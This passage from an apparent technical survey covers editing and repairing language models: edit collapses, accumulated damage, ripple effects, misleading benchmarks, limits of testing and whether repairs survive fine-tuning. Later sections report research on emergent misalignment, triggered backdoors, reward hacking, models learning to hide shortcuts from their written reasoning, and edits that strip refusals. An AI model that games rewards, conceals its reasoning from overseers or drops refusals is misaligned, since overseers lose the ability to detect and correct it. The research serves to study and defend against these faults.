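Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these collapses to ROME's code. ROME computes the key for a subject by averaging over several texts that put different words in front of the prompt. The published formula uses this average everywhere, but the code used it in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. If k̄ is the average key and k° is the bare one, the code computed

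u = C⁻¹k̄/(k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

This does no harm as long as the two keys are similar, but it can when they differ. Suppose C is the identity matrix, the average key is (1, 0), and the bare key is (0.05, 1). The code then divides by 0.05 and gets u = (20, 0). The output for the bare prompt moves by exactly r, so the edit seems to have worked. But the output for an unrelated key such as (0.6, 0.8) moves by 12r instead of the 0.6r that the correct formula gives.

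*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) measured this divisor in real edits. In GPT-2 XL, it averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.6 for normal ones. Nearly all the damaging edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the first token has no context, and its key is unlike the key of any later token. Putting words in front of the subject removes the difference. Llama 2 mostly avoided the problem because it adds a special marker at the start of every text. Its 21 collapses involved subjects that end with a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

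Using the average key throughout kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity below 71 on the edits that had broken it, but only 5% of those edits took effect, because the prompt alone still produces a different key. All of them took effect when random text preceded the prompt, but users can't be expected to add that text.

The corrected code also made long series of edits possible. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% for the original code. The model no longer collapsed suddenly, but it still degraded gradually. It preferred the right answer for only 59.5% of neighboring facts that the edits should have left unchanged. The figure was 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model.

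### Damage that builds up

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models. They measured performance on eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including math problems and summaries of conversations. Performance mostly fell as the edits accumulated. The least stable method was KN, which changes individual neurons that it associates with a fact. A single KN edit reduced a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's scores to nearly zero on every task.

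Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* that Llama 2 7B stayed fairly stable for about 50 edits with ROME or MEMIT but declined clearly after 100. With MEND, it declined within 20. Larger models weren't more resistant to damage. After 300 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 and Llama 3 scored close to zero, while the smaller GPT-2 XL was largely unchanged.

Such thresholds depend on which facts an engineer edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row hardly affected Llama 2, lowering its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68.1% to 67.3%. But 107 edits chosen from those that had already broken a model destroyed Llama 2.

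To explain the build-up, Ma, Wang and colleagues look at the singular values of the edited matrix. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction q, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction p. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The parts with the largest singular values influence the layer's output most.

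Updates that point in similar directions add up. If an engineer made the same edit ten times, the largest singular value of the combined update would be ten times that of a single edit. Real edits overlap less, but this value still grows large. For MEMIT on Llama 2, it was 7 after 10 edits, 23 after 100, and 935 after 200.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is called PRUNE, a name it shares with the unrelated unlearning method that uses patch networks. It finds every singular value of the combined update that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, and shrinks the excess with a logarithm. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 performed close to its original level with PRUNE and near zero without it. The theory behind the method is less conclusive, because it shows only that an upper limit on the disturbance grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. The actual disturbance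 could stay well below that limit.

### Protecting the dominant directions

In January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, proposed that repeated edits do damage by disturbing the directions with the largest singular values, which they call dominant. They give three pieces of evidence from Llama 3 8B, using GLUE, a collection of language classification tasks, to measure general ability:

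- They rebuilt weight matrices from only the largest parts, up to 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept about 63% of its original performance.
- They added random noise of the same total size to different groups of directions. Noise in the dominant directions did severe damage, while noise in the weakest ones had almost no effect.
- They made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held for about 10 rounds and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. By then, the dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

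The noise test is the best evidence that direction matters as well as size, but it probably exaggerates the difference. The groups had equal sums of singular values, so the dominant group contained the fewest directions, and each direction in it received more noise.

The size of the accumulated updates alone could explain much of the collapse in the editing experiment. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix (a measure of its size) had grown from 106 to 20,947. The updates were about 200 times as large as the original matrix, so little of its original structure could have remained.

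Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, removes the part of each update that touches the dominant directions. It works with any method that changes weights:

1. Select the largest singular values until their sum reaches a chosen share of the total. The k selected parts are the protected ones.
2. Write the update as a sum of terms αᵢⱼpᵢqⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ is the strength of the change from input direction j to output direction i.
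3. Set αᵢⱼ to zero if i or j is one of the k protected directions, and apply the rest.

If a matrix has two directions and the first is protected, an update has four strengths. When these are 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row, REVIVE keeps only the 1. The edited layer then responds to the protected input direction exactly as before. AlphaEdit also removes part of the update, but it uses a sample of Wikipedia facts to determine what to protect. REVIVE uses the weights themselves, so it doesn't depend on which texts an engineer sampled. But it confines every change to the weaker directions, and a rare but important behavior might depend on those.

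Adding REVIVE to an editing method preserved much more of the model's general ability. During a series of 10,000 edits to Llama 3, GLUE performance fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit alone. Versions with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of the original performance after all 10,000 edits. REVIVE also kept the norm of the GPT-J matrix at 163, so we can't tell from these results whether size or direction matters more.

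The table shows how 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 affected the facts themselves. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which the model preferred the desired answer to the alternative, so guessing would score about 50. NSE is a method that edits selected neurons.

| Method | Edited facts | Rephrased prompts | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
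| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| PRUNE | 60.0 | 55.7 | 48.6 |
| PRUNE with REVIVE | 80.6 | 69.5 | 54.8 |
| NSE | 77.6 | 44.4 | 86.1 |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9 | 92.3 | 65.7 |

REVIVE made the edits much more successful, but it didn't protect neighboring facts well. With REVIVE added to MEMIT, the score for those facts was still 28 points below the unedited model's. Adding REVIVE to NSE lowered the score for neighboring facts by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high score on neighboring facts can mean that the edits failed to change the model. Failed edits can't fully explain NSE's higher score without REVIVE, though, because NSE alone had raised the score on edited facts from 7% to 78%.

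In the longest test, which used 20,000 CounterFact edits, adding REVIVE to editing methods improved the success of the edits by an average of 75% and the variety of the generated text by 53%. Neither figure measures general ability, and the GLUE results stop at 10,000 edits, so they don't show how much general ability remained after 20,000.

### Effects on safety

Edits unrelated to safety can still make a model less safe. *Should We Really Edit Language Models* (2024) tested edited versions of Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA and on ToxiGen, a test of toxic statements about groups of people. With most editing methods, a few dozen edits worsened the results, but many of the scores improved again after 100 edits. According to the paper, this happened because so many edits had severely disrupted the model's knowledge. A safety score can therefore rise because a model is broken, as it did for the models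 that answered harmful requests with repetitive gibberish after DINM edits.

Edits with harmful content have a stronger effect. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert the accurate answer to one harmful question into Llama 2 7B. They then asked the model other harmful questions, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Averaged across six sensitive topics, the share of unethical replies rose from 28% to 59% for questions on the same topic as the edit and from 31% to 34% for questions on other topics.

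The result was much weaker on a second set of harmful questions, grouped by academic subjects such as history and medicine. The average share on the edited subject rose from 22% to 25%, and it fell for two of the ten subjects. Still, the results show that a single edit can remove refusals well beyond the question it contains. These edits taught the model to answer a question it should have refused, so correcting a harmless fact, such as the name of a company's director, may not have a similar effect.

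Moral judgments seem to be even harder to change one at a time. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited what a model would do in one scenario, or whether it judged one action to be wrong. They then tested the edited models on 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. One edit was enough to shift a model's accuracy on other scenarios, including ones from harder tests. ROME and fine-tuning had larger effects than putting the instruction in the prompt. Edits affected questions about justice and virtue the most and questions about duties the least.

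Whether this spread counts as damage depends on the purpose of the edit. An engineer who wants a generally kinder assistant would welcome it, but one who is changing how an assistant handles one kind of confidential document doesn't want to change its views on lying. Moral accuracy can also drop simply because the model has lost some of its general ability.

### Can parts of a model be changed separately?

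Edits would be easier to confine if each part of a model did only one thing. The natural parts to look at are the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Each neuron multiplies one column of the matrix W by the matching number in the key k and adds the result to the hidden state. For years, the standard view was that these neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

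In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata blames much of the apparent mixing on flaws in early networks and on weak tools. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

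Other work supports parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to extract such concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the most active 8% of the neurons in the selected parts of a Qwen model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

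inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that test on 23 models and allowed the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

The finding most directly relevant to edits comes from Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact.

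Changing one fact can still affect others. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the model recalls either the author of the fourth Gospel or a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron has a single, clear function, but two unrelated facts depend on it. Switching it off to make the model forget the tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of who wrote the Gospel.

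ROME and MEMIT edit weight matrices rather than individual neurons. A ROME update adds a multiple of the same column r to every column of W, with the multiples set by the entries of u. In GPT-2 XL, that can change what all 6,400 neurons in the layer contribute, even if most of the changes are tiny. The dominant directions that REVIVE protects also combine many neurons.

Readable neurons could still help an engineer decide what to test. If an edit strongly changes the column of the "John" neuron, the test set should include questions about other people called John. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. The same comparison should be possible for an edited model.

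### What usual tests miss

Locality is a stricter measure than drawdown because average accuracy can stay the same when individual answers change. If an edit makes 4% of a model's answers newly wrong and 4% newly right, accuracy doesn't change, even if all the new errors are about drug doses. To find these errors, an engineer has to compare the original and edited models question by question and count new errors separately for each important category.

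General benchmarks are also a poor guide to safety. *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs* (2024) compared edited versions of Llama 2 7B that differed in how often they gave harmful answers in the form of pseudocode. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the version that gave harmful answers most often scored 44.7%, the version that gave them least often scored 44.9%, and the unedited model scored 45.2%.

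A test may find no failures only because it is too small. The sampling calculation for leakage, the rate at which answers change outside an update's scope, also works for failures. If n random prompts produce no failures, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 prompts. A model that handles 100 million requests could therefore still fail on up to 100,000 of them. The true number may be far lower, but the engineer would need about 3 million prompts without a failure to show that it is below 100.

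The ROME collapses were rare enough for tests of this kind to miss them. On Llama 2, they occurred in 21 of 21,919 edits, or about 0.1%. A researcher who tried 1,000 randomly chosen edits would have had a 38% chance of seeing no collapses. Averages would also have hidden them. A collapse lowered Llama 2's accuracy on one multiple-choice test from 78% to 51%, but the average over all the separately edited models would have fallen by only about 0.03 percentage points. Yang and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the problem for these two reasons.

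A small rise in a failure rate that wasn't zero to begin with is even harder to detect. Suppose an edit raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 1% to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard significance test, an engineer needs about 163,000 harmful prompts each for the original and edited models. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce that number if their refusals don't vary much from run to run.

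Random prompts also often miss rare subjects. If one request in 10,000 concerns a particular poison, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random prompts will include none about it. An edit could then remove every refusal on that subject without causing any failures in the test, even though 100 million requests would include about 10,000 on it. Testing 3,000 prompts about that poison alone would give a useful upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary users, but not for attackers, who search for prompts that work.

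## Does a repair reach other cases of the same fault?

A repair often fixes some other cases of the same fault, but common tests overstate how many, and testing alone can't show that the fault is completely gone. The repair may fix only the cases in the repair set, remove the fault entirely, or hide the fault without removing it.

Suppose an assistant tells people to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined, and an engineer corrects its answers to ten questions about them. The ten corrected answers look the same whether the repair fixed only those cases, removed the fault, or hid it. If it fixed only those cases, the assistant still gives the dangerous advice when asked an eleventh question. If it removed the fault, the assistant never suggests the mixture. If it hid the fault, the assistant warns against mixing when a user asks directly, but still writes cleaning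 plans that put both products in one bucket.

Patches for image networks mostly fixed only the specific cases listed for repair. Some of the safety edits, and fine-tuning on foggy digits, also corrected many cases that were not used in the repair.

### What should change along with a fact

Edits to facts are a useful first case because logic determines what else should change. If an edit moves Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change its answers about his league and country of residence, but not about his nationality. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects. Some edits have many ripple effects. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in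 Rome.

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits with test questions. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question check that the edit spreads far enough:

- Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
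- The edit should also hold when a question uses Prince's full name.

Two more tests check that the edit doesn't change facts it should leave alone. The model should still name Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, as his sister, and its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The edits usually changed the fact itself but often failed on its consequences. The models handled the consequences best when the prompt stated the new fact and the weights were left unchanged, although they still made many errors. The edits' failures fit the way ROME and MEMIT work, since a question that starts from Carminowe doesn't use the edited key.

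Newer methods haven't solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. The table shows how many related facts the edits updated correctly, and how many of the model's correct answers became wrong when they should have stayed the same. PMET is related to MEMIT, and GLAME uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits.

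| Method | Related facts updated | Facts that should have stayed but changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, an edit was slightly more likely to break a nearby fact that should have stayed the same than to update one that should have changed. The facts that should have stayed the same are often about the same subject as the edited one, so they are much harder to preserve than the answers to the unrelated questions in a standard locality test. AlphaEdit did worst at preserving them. Its protected sample comes from Wikipedia at large and may not include other facts about the edited subject.

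It is hard to extend a repair to related cases without damaging other behavior, because the same weight change causes both effects. Huang and colleagues found that facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were close to the edited key. Facts that should have changed were most likely to change correctly when their keys were a moderate distance away. Very close keys cause problems when they need different new values, because a single matrix has to produce all of them. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their new values are 5 apart, the edited matrix must stretch the difference by a factor of 50, which is likely to alter the outputs for other nearby keys.

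Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, therefore chooses the new values for all the related facts together. It gives close keys similar values and penalizes large changes to keys that resemble those of facts it should preserve. If the planned values don't produce the right answers, JNO cancels the edit, which leaves the fault in place. Huang and colleagues report improvements of at least 7% in both spread and preservation.

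### Does the edited model give the new answer?

Many published success rates come from a test that gives the model part of the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this test. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when a user asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. After the model predicts each token, the test replaces it with the correct one before the model predicts the next, a procedure called teacher forcing. The test also stops once the output is as long as the right answer, and it gives partial credit for matching tokens.

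None of this help is available in real use. If the model starts with a wrong token, it builds the rest of the answer on that mistake. Even a model that starts with the right name may keep generating text after the name. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an edited model repeated Röntgen's full name over and over.

QAEdit is a more realistic test than the usual one, built from 19,249 ordinary trivia and search questions. The edited model gets a task instruction and generates its whole answer unaided, including where it ends, and a second language model grades the result. The researchers tried six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, correcting one wrong answer at a time. Average success on the edited questions was 95.6% by the usual test and 38.9% by the realistic one. On rephrased questions, it was 77.9% and 35.1%.

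Under realistic testing, edited models did almost as well on average on rephrased questions as on the edited ones. The larger problem was getting a clean answer to either. Results also varied widely between methods. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 8B got 69.1% of the edited questions and 57.0% of the rephrased ones right, compared with 1.8% and 10.3% after editing with GRACE.

Much of the gap comes from what a model writes after the right answer. In a separate test on Llama 3, ROME's success rate was 78.3% when the researchers cut each answer to the right length and 55.6% when they let the model finish. These errors matter even more in a safety repair, because the text after the cut could be a harmful answer that follows an apology.

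Most editing methods became almost useless after 1,000 edits made one after another. Models edited with FT-M, a method based on fine-tuning, still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but their results show that this figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3%. However, the three models edited with FT-M scored only between 0.4% and 20% on unrelated questions.

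### Did the model learn a fact or a word?

An edit can also pass a fair test on the original question by tying a name to an answer, regardless of what the sentence means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by changing the question in two ways. In one of their examples, an edit changes the model's answer for the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the sentence ends in "is not". It should also judge it true that her mother language is English.

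They tested nine methods with 2,000 edits each. The table shows MEMIT's results on four datasets. Higher scores are better in every column except the one for negated sentences, where lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3 8B, negated | Qwen2.5 7B, plain | Qwen2.5 7B, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% | 48.8% |
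| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 58.0% | 13.6% |

Negation causes trouble for these methods because of how they choose a key. The key for "Darrieux" depends only on the text up to that point, so it is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edited layer retrieves the value for "English" in both cases, and only later computation can take the "not" into account. Negation also had little effect when it was part of the edit itself. When Liu and colleagues used edits such as "is not English", MEMIT still made Llama 3 complete the sentence without "not" with the edited answer for 81.5% of the Multi-CounterFact facts.

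But their claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to at most 8.2% of negated sentences after editing with any of the nine methods, so the edited models often did respond to the negation. Unedited language models also tend to overlook "not", so a fair baseline is how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with its old answer.

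The true-or-false results are harder to dismiss. For more than half of the Multi-CounterFact edits, Qwen completed the sentence with the new answer but failed to judge the same statement true. It apparently still relied on the old fact when judging statements. An engineer who repairs a dangerous belief should therefore test the repair with several kinds of questions, including some whose answers don't contain the corrected words.

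### When narrow training spreads widely

Fine-tuning can instead change far more than its examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws the answer didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The same effect appeared in open models, most clearly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

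Training on flawed code didn't make the model hostile when the users in the examples asked for that code for a computer security class. Without that context, the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code.

The effects of training on good examples can spread in the same way. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers in their test had returned to zero. Good examples on an unrelated subject also worked.

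This is the most encouraging result for fixing a broad fault with few examples, since 120 examples is only 2% of the 6,000 that Betley and colleagues used to cause such a fault. However, GPT-4o behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the new examples may only have restored behavior it already had. A fault that was there from the start could take much more data to fix.

A model can also score zero on a fixed set of questions and still have the fault. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers with the trigger and behaved normally without it, so an engineer who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing to repair.

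Misbehavior does not always spread this far. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks that allow reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The models consistently learned to take the shortcuts, but they behaved very badly in only some tests of other behavior. How far a small repair spreads may be just as hard to predict.

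### Removing the signs of a fault

A penalty can also teach a model to hide a fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions a shortcut the model is about to take. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Of the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

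If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them silent, it would have taken 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model admitted would have fallen by only 10%. An engineer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the fault had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run. In the accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

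Some models may learn to do this more easily than others. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from the run and notes that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning.

The reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. Engineers can limit side effects by adding a KL penalty, which discourages a model's outputs from drifting away from the original model's. In the experiments with open models, adding this penalty during training led the models to take shortcuts while their reasoning falsely described solving the task. The original model's reasoning was presumably about solving the task, so a model can keep the penalty low by still writing that kind of reasoning and changing only the final answer.

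### Can tests show that a fault is gone?

No finite list of tests can prove that an edit has removed a behavior from every input in a continuous region. Uddin and colleagues prove this by constructing networks that pass every test on the list but still have the behavior on another input in the region. In their experiments, the behavior is a skill, meaning a rule that a program can check, such as whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. An edit removes the skill from a region if a particular output of the network is zero or less for every input there.

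The researchers' main example is a network with two inputs. An edit switches off some of its nodes to remove one skill, and a proof showed that the edit preserved a second skill. The first skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which the researchers' grid test missed because the band lay between grid points 0.002 apart. The skill was gone at all 40,401 points of the 201-by-201 grid they used to test the region, and at 300 random points.

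Three ReLU nodes are enough to create such a band. They add this term to the output:

1,000 × [max(0, x − c + 0.0006) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − 0.0006)]

The term is zero until x comes within 0.0006 of c. It rises to 0.6 at c, falls back to zero 0.0006 past c, and stays there because the three slopes cancel. If the rest of the output is −0.3, the total is positive only within 0.0003 of c. When c is 0.701 and the nearest grid points are 0.700 and 0.702, every test on the grid gives −0.3, but the output at 0.701 is 0.3.

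The same trick defeats any fixed list of tests, because a finite number of test inputs always leaves gaps. It also defeats a tester who uses earlier answers to choose the next input, as long as the choice follows a fixed rule. Suppose such a tester approves a network that has really lost the skill. Someone could note which inputs the tester tried and add a narrow peak between them, which gives the network the skill again. The tester would get the same answers, so it would try the same inputs and approve the altered network too. Any such tester that approves a good network therefore also approves some bad ones.

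The theorem doesn't cover random testing, because nobody can place the peak between test points that haven't been chosen yet. The band in the example takes up about 0.15% of the region, so 2,000 random inputs would have had a 95% chance of hitting it. But random testing can only show that any remaining faulty part is probably small, and the peak can be made narrower and so harder to hit. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that analyze the weights, such as the solver that found the band.

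The proof shows only that bad networks exist, not how common they are, so Uddin and colleagues also checked networks they had trained in the ordinary way. They found no cases among 160 networks with two or three inputs, and three among 160 with four or five. Each of the three passed tests on a full grid of inputs and on 1,000 random ones, but the solver found an input where the skill survived. Two million more random inputs missed the surviving part, which puts it below about 1.5 millionths of the input space. Ordinary users might never come across such a small region, but an attacker with access to the weights could search for it with a solver.

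### What an analysis of the weights can certify

The solver splits each ReLU into two cases and searches the region for an input on which the skill survives. If it proves that no such input exists, the removal is guaranteed throughout the region. Uddin and colleagues obtained this proof for a simplified transformer with a hidden state of only 8 numbers, covering every sequence of six tokens. For most larger versions, a single query exceeded the five-minute limit.

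For a standard transformer, they used computed bounds on the output instead. Their largest certified model has two layers, four attention heads and a hidden state of 64 numbers, compared with 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. They proved that an edit removed one skill and preserved another, even with small errors of up to 0.0091 and 0.0079 in the numbers that represent the input tokens.

Replacing one token with another moved those numbers by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified distance. For this model, the proof therefore covers slightly disturbed versions of the chosen inputs but not rephrased ones.

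Removing a skill's output also doesn't always remove the information behind it. In one small network whose two skills shared nodes, the solver proved that an edit had removed a skill. Before the edit, changing the input the skill depended on could move the output by up to 63. Afterward, it could still move the output by up to 10, though not enough to restore the skill within the region. In a network that kept the two skills separate, the largest possible change fell from 22 to less than 0.001.

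All of these proofs also require an exact specification of the skill, which is easy to write for counting quotation marks but not for dangerous advice.

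## Do repairs survive further training?

Repairs often don't survive further training, and no certificate guarantees that they will. In published tests, edited facts usually faded when researchers trained the model on something unrelated. Training on a hundred harmless examples was enough to make some safety-trained models answer most harmful requests. Lost refusals are easy to restore, though, so a developer can limit the problem by testing and repairing the model after every round of training.

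### Why a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to one particular set of weights. In the three-node network repaired by hand, a weight change of 0.6 brought the output at x = 0.5 to exactly −0.8, the upper limit. If later training reduced that change to 0.59, the output would be −0.795 and the network would break the specification again. A repair with a wider margin would tolerate a larger shift. Eamaz and Soltanalian's certificates cover a whole set of weight changes, but ordinary training may still move the weights outside that set.

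Freezing the repair doesn't help if the network beneath it changes. In Fu and Li's two-input example, the patch subtracts 0.9 at the point (0.9, 0.9), which lowers the output from 2.6 to 1.7 and brings it within the allowed range of 0 to 2. Suppose further training fixes the fault, so that the network outputs 0.5 there without the patch. The patch still subtracts 0.9, so the output becomes −0.4, which is below the allowed range. Training also moves the borders of the linear regions, while the patch keeps acting on the old region. Memory-based edits have a similar weakness, because retrained layers may give an input a different hidden state from the one stored in the memory.

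A lookup table of final answers is safer because its entries stay correct even if the network changes. But the retrained network can make new mistakes on inputs outside the table.

Rechecking a finite repair set is quick, because an engineer only has to run the new network on each input. The time needed to check whole regions varies widely. ReachECO certified each repaired cruise controller in seconds, so checking after every update would be practical there. In Goldberger and colleagues' collision-avoidance test, the verifier ran for days without producing a result.

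### What tests of the current model can't show

Without a certificate, an engineer has to rely on tests, which don't show how the model will behave after further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited queries to a model can't establish that it will stay safe after one more training step. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function but behave differently after the same step.

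Suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. One has the weights 1 and 1, and the other has 10 and 0.1, so both return their input x unchanged. Each network then takes one gradient step at x = 1 to lower its output, with a step size of 0.01. Each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. The weights of 1 and 1 become 0.99 and 0.99, which lowers the output from 1 to about 0.98. The weights of 10 and 0.1 become 9.999 and 0, which lowers the output to 0. For larger networks, the proof uses weights that make the step produce a particular forbidden answer.

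Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained two small language models to pass safety tests but fail them after one more training step on harmless examples. On one set of harmful instructions, that step cut the share of safe replies from about 95% for both models to 9% for one and 4% for the other. The original models hardly changed after the same step. The failure depended on the kind of training data, since a step on math problems barely triggered it.

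Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile. But their result means that a developer who expects a model to be fine-tuned should also test a copy fine-tuned on similar data.

### How edited facts fade

Cheng and colleagues tested whether factual edits last, using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, making up to 10,000 edits. Then they trained the models on unrelated questions with full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

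The table shows the success rate, in percent, for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The later training used commonsense questions.

| Model and editing method | After editing | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
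| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama 2 by 42.8 points, from 93.23% to 50.45%, and full fine-tuning lowered it by almost 69 points. DoRA's results were within about three points of LoRA's in all six cases. The drop was sometimes larger after more edits. On GPT-J, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate by about 15 points after 1,000 edits and 30 points after 10,000.

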